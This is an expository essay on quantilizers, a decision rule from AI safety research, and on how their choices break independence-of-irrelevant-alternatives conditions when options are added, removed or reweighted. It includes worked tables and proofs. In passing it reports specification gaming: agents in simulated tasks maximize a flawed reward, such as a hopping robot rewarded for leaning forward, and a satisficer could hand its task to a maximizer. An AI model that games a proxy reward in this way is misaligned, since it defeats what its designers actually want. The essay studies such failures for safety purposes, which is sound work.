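# How quantilizer choices depend on the base distribution, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

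## What a quantilizer is, and what independence of irrelevant alternatives requires

A quantilizer is a decision rule for AI agents that picks at random among the better options instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, described it in an online post on 28 September 2015 and then in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. The rule needs a utility function, which ranks the actions, and a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designer trusts to be ordinary or safe. The agent draws its action at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, as ranked by the utility function.

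Because q is a fraction of the whole base distribution, low-ranked options help determine where the top q begins. Adding a poor option that the agent will never pick can therefore change how likely it is to pick each of the good ones. Several conditions in theories of rational choice, all called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", rule out this kind of influence. Judging whether a quantilizer's sensitivity to such options is a defect requires exact statements of the quantilizer's rule and of these conditions.

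### The rule

Write γ(a) for the base probability of an action a, and U(a) for its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. Let G(a) be the total base probability of all the actions with higher expected utility than a. If no two actions tie, the q-quantilizer (for q above 0 and up to 1) picks a with probability

- γ(a)/q, if G(a) + γ(a) ≤ q;
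- (q − G(a))/q, if G(a) < q < G(a) + γ(a);
- 0, if G(a) ≥ q.

A quantilizer starts with the best action and goes down the ranking, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. At most one action, the threshold option, would take the total past q, and only the part of its base probability needed to reach q is included. The included probabilities are then multiplied by 1/q so that they sum to 1.

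Suppose an assistant orders dinner for someone. Its base distribution is how often ordinary diners order each dish, and its utility function is how much it predicts the person will enjoy each one.

| Dish, best first | Base probability (also q = 1) | q = 0.25 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasting menu | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Curry | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Fish | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pasta | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
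| Soup | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.25, the tasting menu and the curry use 0.10 of the 0.25. The fish is the threshold option. Only 0.15 of its 0.20 base probability fits, so the quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.15/0.25 = 0.60.

The outer columns show the two extremes. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer over the support of the base distribution (the actions with a base probability above zero). On this menu, it already does so at q = 0.02. At every q, it never chooses an action that ordinary diners never take, however high that action's expected utility. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes quantilization as interpolating between imitation and optimization.

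Ties need a further rule. One version of the definition splits the remaining probability among actions tied at the threshold in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey, following Taylor's paper, lets the designer order tied actions arbitrarily. Both versions give the same expected utility but different probabilities for the tied actions. A designer who orders them arbitrarily should at least use the same order for every menu, since changing the order between menus would add another inconsistency.

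### Why anyone would want it

The case for quantilizers starts from the fact that a utility function rarely covers everything its designer cares about. The abstract of Taylor's paper, which MIRI's *New paper* reprinted in November 2015, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer searches for the extreme of its utility function, where an omission is most likely to matter. Sampling from the top tenth of what people ordinarily do still favors good results, but it rarely selects a bizarre action, because bizarre actions have little base probability.

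Satisficing, an older and related idea, means accepting any action whose expected utility meets some threshold. One objection is that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to act for it, since this would easily meet the threshold. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if its base distribution makes delegating to a maximizer very unlikely, so the protection depends on the base distribution.

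Taylor's second post, *Another view of quantilizers* (January 2016), starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people optimize for it. On this view, the utility function is an estimate of the true objective. The designer knows only that it does not overrate actions by much on average over the base distribution, not which actions it overrates. If the errors could be wherever they would do the most harm, the best response is to quantilize, or to do nothing if even quantilizing could give a value below zero.

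### The cost guarantee and the caps

Taylor's central result bounds the expected cost of a quantilizer's action. Let c be any function that gives each action a cost of zero or more, where the cost stands for whatever the utility function leaves out. Even if c is unknown, the expected cost of a q-quantilizer's action is at most 1/q times that of an action drawn from the base distribution. MIRI gives the examples of at most 10 times the cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

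This guarantee holds exactly when no action's probability exceeds its base probability divided by q, a limit we call the action's cap. The proof takes two steps.

1. If P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, multiply both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and add up over all actions. The result is the cost guarantee.
2. If the guarantee holds for every cost function, it holds for the one that charges 1 for a single action a and nothing for the rest. The expected costs are then just P(a) and γ(a), so P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

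The quantilizer is the distribution that maximizes expected utility within the caps. If a distribution within the caps gives probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected utility without breaking any cap. The best distribution therefore fills the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The action at which this happens is the threshold option, and everything below it gets zero probability. So for a given q, no other rule with the same cost guarantee has higher expected utility.

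In the dinner example, suppose the person is allergic to something in the tasting menu, so that choosing it does 100 units of harm, while the other dishes do none. The utility function measures only taste, so it leaves this harm out. An ordinary diner's expected harm is 2. The 0.25-quantilizer picks the tasting menu with probability 0.08, so its expected harm is 8, exactly the limit of four times the ordinary diner's. A maximizer's expected harm is 100.

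The guarantee covers only one decision at a time. Two draws with q = 1/8 can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. The guarantee also depends on whatever the utility function leaves out only being able to lower performance. Carey writes true performance as the utility function plus an unknown term, and assumes that this term averages at least −k over the base distribution. If the unknown term can never be positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected utility minus k/q, and no other rule has a better guarantee. If the term can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad it can be, plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it has no bound in either direction, only imitation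 has any guarantee.

Carey also tried the rule on three simulated tasks in which the reward given to the agent differed from the true score. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while the true score measured staying up and moving along. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the given reward did well on it but badly on the true score, where the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, a car between hills and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents only approximated the rule, using a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so the results are better evidence about that approximation than about the theorem. LessWrong's index page describes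 the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design someone could build, which seems about right.

### Three conditions under one name

The conditions all compare choices across menus, where a menu is the set of options available in one decision. A café that sells tea and coffee, and sometimes cocoa, can illustrate them.

**Contraction consistency** is the economist Amartya Sen's property α. If a chooser may take an option from a menu, they may still take it after other options are removed. For example, if a customer sometimes orders tea when the café has all three drinks, tea must still be a possible order once the cocoa runs out. For a chooser who randomizes, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, take "may" to mean "does with positive frequency". The condition then depends only on whether each option's probability is zero.

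**Regularity** is a condition on the probabilities themselves. It requires that adding an option to the menu never raises the probability of choosing any existing option, so adding cocoa must not make anyone more likely to order tea. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, trace the condition to Block and Marschak (1960). According to *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on which clothing sizes a shop should stock, regularity is commonly considered the weakest form of rational choice.

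**Luce's ratio condition**, from the psychologist Duncan Luce's work in the 1950s, requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If tea outsells coffee three to two without cocoa on the menu, it must also do so with cocoa. Luce proved that when every option has some chance of being chosen, the condition holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive weight and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all options on the menu.

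The table shows four ways in which a hundred customers might respond when cocoa arrives, and which conditions survive that one change.

| Tea / coffee before | Tea / coffee / cocoa after | Contraction consistency | Regularity | Ratio condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 / 50 | holds | holds | holds |
| 60 / 40 | 60 / 10 / 30 | holds | holds | fails |
| 60 / 40 | 70 / 10 / 20 | holds | fails | fails |
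| 0 / 100 | 10 / 60 / 30 | fails | fails | fails |

The ratio condition implies regularity, and regularity implies contraction consistency. The first implication follows from the Choice Axiom, Luce's other formulation of the ratio condition. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing a from a large menu A equals the probability that the choice from A falls in a smaller menu B, contained in A and including a, times the probability of choosing a from B alone. The probability of the choice falling in B is at most 1, so a is never more likely to be chosen from A than from B, which is regularity. Contraction consistency follows because if a has positive probability in the large menu and is at least as probable in the small one, its probability there is positive too.

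The strength of the ratio condition depends on how it treats options with zero probability. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat the condition as equivalent to the Choice Axiom, provided it covers every pair of options whose ratio is defined, which excludes only 0/0. A weaker version compares two options only on menus where both have positive probability, and it does not imply regularity. Suppose coffee has weight 9 and tea has weight 1, so tea gets a tenth of the orders. Then cocoa is added with weight 1, and customers stop considering coffee. The ratios between the drinks customers still consider have not changed, but tea's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. Caliari and Petri study rules like this, which first narrow the menu and then randomize by weight over what is left, under the name General Luce Models. Quantilizers also give many options a probability of exactly zero, so the strict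 version is the one to use for them.

None of the converse implications holds. The standard example of regularity without the ratio condition comes from travel. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2021) describes three equally good routes, two of which share most of their length. Luce's formula gives each route a third of the traffic. A more sensible forecast gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the overlapping routes, since those two are nearly the same route. If only one of the overlapping routes were open, the natural forecast would be an even split, so opening the other changes the ratio of traffic on the separate route to traffic on the first overlapping route from 1:1 to 2:1. Neither existing route gains traffic, so regularity still holds. It holds in every random utility model, as *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice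 and Nested Logit* (2021) notes. In these models, utilities vary at random and each chooser takes the option with the highest utility at the moment, so adding an option can never make an existing one come top more often.

An ordinary choice rule can also satisfy contraction consistency (α) but violate regularity. Suppose a customer accepts any drink within two points of the best one on offer, and picks among the acceptable drinks with equal probability. Tea scores 8.5, coffee 7.5 and juice 7.2, so each gets a third. Adding cocoa at 10 makes coffee and juice unacceptable, and tea rises from a third to a half, which violates regularity. Contraction consistency still holds, because removing drinks never raises the best score, so an acceptable drink stays acceptable as long as it is on the menu. The customer violates what Sen called property β: if two options are both acceptable on a small menu,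 any larger menu containing it must keep both or drop both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*, α and β together are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference when a choice function covers every menu of up to three options. Caliari and Petri prove that, for rules that narrow the menu and then randomize by weight, regularity holds under all possible weights exactly when the narrowing step satisfies both α and β.

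So it is a little loose to call regularity the probabilistic version of property α, as several economists do. Regularity, property α and the ratio condition are equivalent for a chooser who always takes one definite option, and they differ only when choice is random.

Two other principles have confusingly similar names. Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns voting, and requires that society's ranking of two candidates depend only on how the voters rank those two. It is one of the conditions that no social welfare function can meet all at once, as Sen (2008) recounts in *Social choice*. The independence axiom of expected utility theory concerns gambles, and says that anyone who prefers gamble X to gamble Y must also prefer X mixed with a third gamble to Y mixed with the same gamble in the same proportions. Luce added to the confusion over Arrow by presenting his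 own axiom as a probabilistic formulation of Arrow's principle. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do find a link to Arrow, but to his work on individual choice rather than voting. They show that a random choice rule satisfies Luce's Choice Axiom exactly when the set of options it may choose obeys Arrow's form of the weak axiom and the probabilities within that set follow the ordinary rule for conditioning.

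A quantilizer passes all three tests at both extremes of q, given fixed weights and no ties. At q = 1 it follows Luce's formula, with the base distribution supplying the weights. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer, which takes the same best option from every menu that contains it. In between, a quantilizer can fail, and the size of the failure depends on q and the weights.

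## Calculating how the choice changes when options are added, removed or reweighted

Comparing choices across menus requires knowing how the base distribution changes with the menu. Assume for now that each option has the same weight on every menu, and that its base probability is its weight divided by the menu's total weight. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the special case in which all outcomes have equal weight, so the base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. They show that quantilizers, like many other decision rules, favor the larger of two sets of outcomes under most rearrangements of the utility function. Real base distributions may not keep fixed weights, but the assumption separates the effect of the quantilizer's rule from the effect of a changing base distribution.

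### The weight formula

Take an option with weight w on a menu with total weight W, and let H be the combined weight of the options that rank higher. The quantilizer selects a total weight of qW, which we can call the quota. Once the higher options have used up H, the option gets the remaining qW − H, except that it cannot get less than zero or more than its own weight. Dividing by the quota turns weight into probability:

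P = min(w, max(0, qW − H)) / (qW)

For the fish in the dinner example, this gives 0.60, as before.

An option's probability is the smaller of its cap, w/(qW), and the leftover probability, 1 − H/(qW). The leftover is what remains after the higher options are assigned their probabilities, and it counts as zero if negative. Carey writes the threshold option's probability in this leftover form. To find how a change to the menu affects an option, it is enough to calculate the new cap and leftover.

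Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by W shows that only w/W and H/W matter, so doubling every weight changes nothing. Moving weight among the options ranked above a given option, or among those ranked below it, doesn't change its chance of being chosen. Utilities matter only through the ranking, so a slightly disappointing option at the bottom of the menu has the same effect on the others as a catastrophic one of equal weight.

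The running example uses q = 0.2 and a menu of four options, A, B, C and D. Their total weight is 10, so the quota is 2. A and B have a weight of 1 each and together fill the quota, so the quantilizer picks each of them half the time. The table also shows the effect of adding either E or F to the menu.

| Option | Utility | Weight | A to D (quota 2) | With E (quota 4) | With F (quota 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
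| F | 5 | 1 | – | – | 0.455 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.091 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 10 | – | 0 | – |

### Adding a worse option

Adding E doubles the total weight, so the quota rises from 2 to 4. A and B fill only 2 of that, and C fills the other 2. The quantilizer never picks E, because options with a total weight of 10 rank above it. But adding E raises the probability of choosing C from 0 to 1/2.

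This violates contraction consistency, because the quantilizer may choose C from the menu of five but not from the menu of four. It also violates regularity, because adding E raised the probability of C. The ratio condition fails too, because A was infinitely more likely than C before E was added and is half as likely afterward.

Any random choice rule, not just a quantilizer, breaks regularity if adding an option it never picks changes the probabilities of the old options. Those probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the addition, so if one falls, another must rise.

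Adding weight v at the bottom affects the old options in the same way as raising q. The quota becomes q(W + v), while the weight above each old option stays the same. A quantilizer on the old menu would have the same quota if its q were q(W + v)/W. So with E on the menu, the 0.2-quantilizer gives A to D the same probabilities as a 0.4-quantilizer would without E. The table shows the effect of increasing E's weight.

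| Weight of E | Equivalent q on A to D | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90 | none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When E's weight is 40, the equivalent q reaches 1, so the quantilizer picks A to D in proportion to their weights, which is imitation on the old menu, and still never picks E. If E's weight is higher, the quota exceeds the combined weight of the better options, and E gets some of the probability.

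As the quota grows, C's probability rises until the quota is just large enough to include all of C's weight, then falls. Its peak is w/(H + w) = 3/5. D's probability peaks at 5/10, at a larger quota. A's probability can only fall, because nothing ranks above A, so its leftover is always 1 and only its cap changes.

The exact condition for a rise takes three steps. Suppose weight v joins the menu below some option x.

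1. The larger total lowers x's cap and, if H is above zero, raises its leftover. So x can gain only if something ranks above it and its leftover, not its cap, was the smaller of the two numbers. In other words, x must have been the threshold option or an option that got nothing.
2. x must get something afterwards, so the new quota q(W + v) must exceed H. This means q > H/(W + v).
3. x's new cap must exceed its old probability, so w/(q(W + v)) must be greater than 1 − H/(qW). Rearranged, this is q < H/W + w/(W + v).

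So the addition raises x exactly when H > 0 and

H/(W + v) < q < H/W + w/(W + v).

When E is added, this range is 0.05 to 0.15 for B, 0.1 to 0.35 for C, and 0.25 to 0.75 for D. The ranges overlap, so adding E breaks regularity at every q strictly between 0.05 and 0.75. When q is 0.05 or less, the quantilizer chooses A from both menus. When q is 0.75 or more, the selection is broad enough that no old option gains probability.

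Contraction consistency fails over a narrower range of q than regularity does, because x's probability must rise from zero. This requires H/(W + v) < q ≤ H/W. At q = 0.25, for example, regularity fails because adding E raises C's probability from 0.2 to 0.6. Contraction consistency holds because C's probability was already positive and D's is zero with or without E.

An added option that is never picked can move no more probability between the other options than its own base probability. Each unit of selected weight carries probability 1/(qW) before the addition and 1/(q(W + v)) after it, so it loses a share v/(W + v) of its probability. That share equals the new option's base probability. E has a base probability of 0.5 on the menu of five, and adding it moves 0.5 from A and B to C. An unpicked option with a base probability of 0.01 can move at most 0.01, whatever q is. Adding a small total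 weight of low-ranked options therefore has a small effect, although many small additions can accumulate into a large one.

People's choices show a similar pattern in the attraction effect, where adding a product that is plainly worse than an existing one makes people more likely to buy the existing one. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) uses this effect to separate two levels in a hierarchy of random choice rules, because every rule at the narrower level satisfies regularity and the attraction effect violates it. The parallel is only partial, because the attraction effect depends on which existing product the new one resembles and is inferior to. E does not have to resemble C, and it would have helped any other option in C's place in the ranking.

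Choice overload, in which a larger menu leaves people worse off, is a closer comparison. Caliari and Petri identify it with regularity violations that reduce welfare. Adding E fits this description because it lowers the quantilizer's expected utility from 3.5 to 2.75 even though every old option is still available. One cause they examine is that people discriminate less finely between options as the menu grows, so they accept worse ones. A quantilizer's selectivity depends on where the new weight ranks rather than on the length of the menu, and adding F makes it more selective.

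### Adding a better option

With F on the menu, the quota is 2.2. F and A fill 2 of it, leaving 0.2 for B. A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.455, and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.091. No old option becomes more likely, so regularity and contraction consistency both hold. But the ratio condition fails, because A and B were equally likely before and A is now five times as likely as B.

Regularity holds when an option with weight v is added above x. The cap w/(qW) falls because W rises. The share ranked above x rises from H/W to (H + v)/(W + v), because H is less than W, so the leftover falls too. The probability of x is the smaller of the cap and the leftover, so it falls if it was positive and stays at zero otherwise.

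Adding F reduces the quota shared by the old options from qW to q(W + v) − v, a loss of (1 − q)v. The ratios between the old options change because the quantilizer removes this weight from the lowest options it was selecting, starting at the bottom, whereas under Luce's formula every old option would lose the same proportion of its probability. Given that it does not pick F, the quantilizer behaves on the old menu like one with q reduced by (1 − q)v/W, which here lowers it from 0.2 to 0.12. For any q below 1, adding an option at the top leaves all the old ratios intact only if the quantilizer was already choosing a single option with certainty or the new option is heavy enough to take the whole quota. In the running example, F would need a weight of 2.5 to do that.

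Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues split the Choice Axiom into two requirements, which show more precisely how each addition violates it. The first is that the options that may be chosen from the smaller menu are exactly those that may be chosen from the larger one and are still available, provided there are any. Adding F meets this requirement, since the old options that may be chosen are A and B with or without it. Adding E does not, since it makes C a possible choice. The second is that the probabilities follow the usual rule for conditioning, and both additions fail it. With F on the menu, A has probability 0.455 and the old options together have 0.545, so A should have 0.455/0.545 = 0.833 without F, but it has 0.5. With E on the menu, A has probability 0.25 and the choice always falls among the old options, so A should still have 0.25 without E, but it has 0.5.

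An option added in the middle of the ranking can only lower the probabilities of the options below it, because it is better than they are. It also adds weight below the options ranked above it, which can raise the probability of the threshold option if that option is one of them.

The proof that adding a better option never raises an existing option's probability relies on the quantilizer taking only part of the threshold option. Suppose an implementation instead keeps the whole threshold option and then randomizes by weight. With E on the menu, it keeps A, B and C, whose total weight is 5, and picks A with probability 0.2. If a better option with weight 2.5 is added, the quota becomes 4.5, which the new option, A and B fill exactly. C drops out, and A's probability rises to 0.222. Under the exact quantilizer, A's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.222. Rounding can therefore violate regularity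 when a better option is added, which the exact rule never does.

The rounded version is close to Caliari and Petri's General Threshold-Luce Model, in which a chooser keeps every option within some distance of the best and then randomizes by weight. The distance may vary with the menu. The model also requires that if the chooser keeps one option and rejects another from the same menu, the kept option has the larger weight. Base distributions will often break that requirement, because people ordinarily take the best actions much less often than mediocre ones. In the running example, the quantilizer selects A and rejects C, although A has weight 1 and C has weight 3. Caliari and Petri's theorems about when such a chooser satisfies regularity therefore don't transfer directly to quantilizers.

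### Removing and reweighting options

The same calculations apply when an option is removed. Removing D from the original menu lowers the total weight to 5 and the quota to 1, which A fills alone, so B's probability falls from 0.5 to 0. Although the quantilizer never picked D, removing D turns it into a maximizer. Removing A instead gives B a probability of 0.556 and C a probability of 0.444. Neither probability is lower than before, as regularity requires, but the ratio between them changes.

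This matters for any system that prunes its menu before choosing. Dropping options that a quantilizer would never pick may save computation, but if the quantilizer then renormalizes the base distribution over the remaining options, the effect is the same as lowering q. For example, removing the lowest-ranked options that hold half of the base weight turns a 0.2-quantilizer into a 0.1-quantilizer.

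Pruning in stages makes this worse. Caliari and Petri use a property called path independence, which requires that choosing from a whole menu give the same result as splitting it up, shortlisting from each part and choosing from the combined shortlists. In their threshold model, some set of weights lets the chooser satisfy regularity if and only if the shortlisting is path-independent. A quantilizer's shortlisting isn't path-independent, because it may choose A, B or C from the menu with E, but if it is run again on just those three with their original weights, it chooses A with certainty.

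The outcome is no better if the first stage passes on its probabilities instead of the original weights. Taking the top fifth of the top fifth gives the top twenty-fifth, so the two stages together form a 0.04-quantilizer. This weakens the guarantee from at most 5 times the cost under the original base distribution to at most 25 times. Each stage would still satisfy its guarantee relative to the distribution it received, so checking the stages separately would not reveal the problem.

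The three conditions compare menus with different options, so they don't cover a change in weights on a fixed menu. The formula still applies, and extra weight at a given position in the ranking affects the other options in the same way whether it belongs to a new option or an existing one. For example, raising D's weight from 5 to 15 affects A, B and C exactly as adding E did.

An option's probability never falls when its own weight grows. If w and W both rise by v, the cap goes from w/(qW) to (w + v)/(q(W + v)), which is at least as large, and the leftover rises or stays the same. An option's probability can also rise when its own weight and utility stay the same. Suppose ordinary people start doing D slightly more and A slightly less, so that half a unit of weight moves from A to D. The quota is still 2, but A now fills only 0.5 of it, so A's probability drops to 0.25. B stays at 0.5,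 and the other 0.25 goes to C. Moving weight from C to D instead would have changed no probabilities, since both rank below everything the quantilizer selected before the change.

### Ties

When options have equal utility, the formula applies to the tied group as a whole. Let T be the group's combined weight, and let H be the combined weight of the options with higher utility. The group's probability is min(T, max(0, qW − H)) / (qW). Under the proportional version of the rule, which Turner and Tadepalli use, a member with weight w gets a fraction w/T of that probability.

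When tied options share probability in proportion to their weights, adding an option tied with C can raise C's probability, as adding a worse option can, though by less. If an option with utility 2 and weight 2, tied with C, joins the original menu, the total weight becomes 12 and the quota 2.4. A and B leave 0.4 of the quota for the tied group, so the group's probability is 0.4/2.4 = 0.167, and C gets three fifths of that, or 0.1. C's probability was zero before, so adding an option exactly as good as C violates contraction consistency and regularity. The added weight enlarges the quota, and C gets part of the increase.

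If the designer instead fixes an order among tied options, the earlier proofs apply unchanged. If the twin comes before C, it counts as a better option and C's probability stays at 0, but if it comes after C, it counts as a worse option and C gets the full 0.167. Even without a tie, C's probability jumps from 0 to 0.167 when the twin's estimated utility moves from slightly above C's to slightly below it. Tiny errors in the utility function can therefore strongly affect which of two nearly equal options the quantilizer picks, although they hardly change its expected utility.

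### The limits in q

At q = 1 the quota is the whole of W, which gives Luce's formula. When q is small enough that the best option's weight is at least qW, the quantilizer always picks that option. This holds on every menu from a given collection if q is no larger than the collection's smallest weight divided by its total weight. Options A to F have a total weight of 21 and a smallest weight of 1, so the bound is 1/21, or about 0.048. The bound is exact here because F is both the best option and one of the lightest. Within this bound, if tied options share their probability in proportion to weight, the quantilizer has the general form that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive from the Choice Axiom, in which a chooser finds the best options and then splits the choice between them by fixed weights.

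How close to 0 q must be for a quantilizer to always pick the best option depends on the weights in the collection. If new low-ranked options can keep appearing, no positive q is small enough to guarantee this. For example, a 0.01-quantilizer whose best option has weight 1 sometimes picks the second-best once the total weight exceeds 100.

For every q strictly between 0 and 1, three options are enough to break contraction consistency. Suppose the best option has weight q and the second-best has weight 1 − q. With only these two, the quantilizer always takes the best, because its weight exactly fills the quota. Adding a worse third option of any positive weight enlarges the quota, so the second-best gets some probability. In the simplest case, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses between two equally weighted options and always takes the better one. When a worse third option of the same weight is added,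 the quantilizer takes the best with probability 2/3 and the second-best with probability 1/3.

With equal weights, a short menu can hide the effect. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing among ten or fewer equally weighted options always picks the best one, as a maximizer would, because that option alone makes up at least a tenth of the total weight. With twenty options, it picks each of the best two with probability one half. A designer who tested it only on menus of ten or fewer would see consistent choices but none of the protection that quantilizing was meant to provide.

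## Finding out how the base distribution reacts to a new option

The calculations so far assumed that each option's weight was the same on every menu. Whether this holds for a real base distribution depends on where the designer got it. When a new option appears, the old base probabilities may stay the same, shrink by a common factor, shrink mainly for the options that resemble the new one, or even grow. Adding an option that the quantilizer never picks has a different effect in each case, ranging from nothing to several times the new option's own base probability.

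### A base distribution fixed in advance

Suppose the dinner assistant's base distribution comes from last year's orders, and the restaurant adds ramen. Ramen has no weight because nobody ordered it last year. The 0.25-quantilizer still picks the tasting menu, curry and fish with probabilities 0.08, 0.32 and 0.60, and it never picks the ramen, however much the person would enjoy it. Contraction consistency, regularity and the ratio condition all hold for this addition, because the probabilities of the existing dishes don't change. But the assistant can't pick any new option until someone updates the base distribution, and that person has to decide how much weight to give the ramen and which dishes to take it from.

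A distribution fixed in advance also needs a rule for removals. If the soup sells out, 0.40 of the base probability belongs to an unavailable dish. The obvious rule is to divide the other base probabilities by 0.60 so that they sum to 1 again. The quantilizer then picks the tasting menu with probability 0.133 instead of 0.08, and the expected harm from its allergen rises from 8 to 13.3, even though the quantilizer never picked the soup. So this kind of base distribution protects only against additions.

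### Fixed weights

Dividing each option's weight by the total weight of the available options is the same as conditioning a single probability distribution on the menu. For example, a designer might estimate how often people order each dish across all restaurants, then condition that estimate on the dishes offered tonight. Base distributions built this way satisfy Luce's condition. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* shows that the link between conditioning and Luce's condition also holds with infinitely many options, as long as the options shared by any two overlapping menus also form a menu in the collection.

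A base distribution with fixed weights therefore satisfies all three conditions itself, and the violations calculated earlier come only from selecting the top fraction q. Adding an option that the quantilizer never picks then shifts at most as much probability as the base distribution gives that option.

### One action under several names

With fixed weights, a quantilizer's choices depend on how the options are listed. For example, a uniform base distribution gives every item on the list the same weight. With four options and q = 0.25, the quantilizer always picks the best one, because its base probability equals q. If the worst option is then listed under three names, the available actions are the same, but the list has six items and the best option's base probability drops to 1/6. The quantilizer now picks the best option with probability (1/6)/0.25 = 2/3 and the second-best with probability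 1/3. With nine names for the worst option, it picks each of the other three a third of the time.

Duplicating a good option has the opposite effect. At q = 0.75, a quantilizer with four uniformly weighted options picks each of the best three with probability 1/3. Listing the best option under three names doubles the cap on its probability, and its probability rises to 2/3.

Very few real actions can be counted in only one way. Replying to an email could be one action, two (accept and decline), or as many as there are possible wordings. Summing the probabilities of duplicates helps only when the duplicates divide up a probability that the action would have had anyway. This often happens in language models, which spread probability over different strings with the same meaning. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) measured which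 job candidate GPT-3.5 would pick by summing the probabilities of the different tokens for each candidate's letter. Under a uniform base distribution, each extra name for an option adds weight, so summing would still give the worst option three times the weight of the others. The designer has to count that option once, which requires deciding which descriptions refer to the same action.

### A new option that draws on a similar one

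Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection to fixed weights in 1960. In his example, which Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) quote in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, a listener prefers a Debussy quartet to either of two recordings of a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5, and is indifferent between the two recordings. Luce's formula implies that when all three are on offer, the listener picks Debussy with probability only 3/7. Adding a second recording of the same symphony would therefore make a listener who leans towards Debussy lean towards Beethoven. It seems far more natural for Debussy to keep its 3/5 and for the Beethoven recordings to get 1/5 each.

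In the better-known version, a commuter takes a red bus or a train with probability 0.5 each. Then a blue bus, identical except for its color, starts running on the same route. If the weights stay fixed, the train's probability falls to 1/3. If the blue bus takes probability only from the red one, the train keeps 0.5 and each bus gets 0.25.

A base distribution pooled from many people can easily behave in this second way. If half the commuters always take the train and the other half take whatever bus comes first, the pooled frequencies are 0.5 for the train and 0.25 for each bus. A designer who collects frequencies from a population should expect similar options to take weight from each other, even if no individual pays attention to similarity.

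The effect on a quantilizer depends on whether the two buses are adjacent in the ranking. The table uses q = 0.4. Each cell gives the probabilities of the red bus, the blue bus and the train, in that order.

| Ranking, best first | Before the blue bus | After, with fixed weights | After, blue takes half of red's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, train | 1 / – / 0 | 0.833 / 0.167 / 0 | 0.625 / 0.375 / 0 |
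| Train, red, blue | 0 / – / 1 | 0.167 / 0 / 0.833 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Red, train, blue | 1 / – / 0 | 0.833 / 0 / 0.167 | 0.625 / 0 / 0.375 |
| Blue, train, red | 0 / – / 1 | 0 / 0.833 / 0.167 | 0 / 0.625 / 0.375 |

Substitution works well when the buses rank next to each other, since the train's probability doesn't change and the buses share the probability the red bus had before. Fixed weights do worse when the train ranks first, because adding the blue bus raises the red bus's probability from 0 to 0.167, which violates regularity.

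Substitution does worse when the red bus ranks above the train and the blue bus ranks below it, perhaps because the blue bus is always late. The blue bus takes half of the red bus's weight, so the quantilizer has to include some of the train's weight to fill its quota, and the train's probability rises from 0 to 0.375. With fixed weights it rises only to 0.167. If the blue bus ranks above the train and the red bus below it, no old option becomes more likely.

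The same reasoning applies whenever a new option takes base probability v from one existing option, its twin, and from nothing else. An option that ranks above both or below both keeps the same base probability and the same total above it, so its probability of being chosen stays the same. If the new option ranks below its twin, every option between them has v less base probability above it. An option in between, with base probability w and a total of H above it before the change, becomes more likely to be chosen exactly when H − v < q < H + w. For the train in the third row, this holds for any q between 0.25 and 1.

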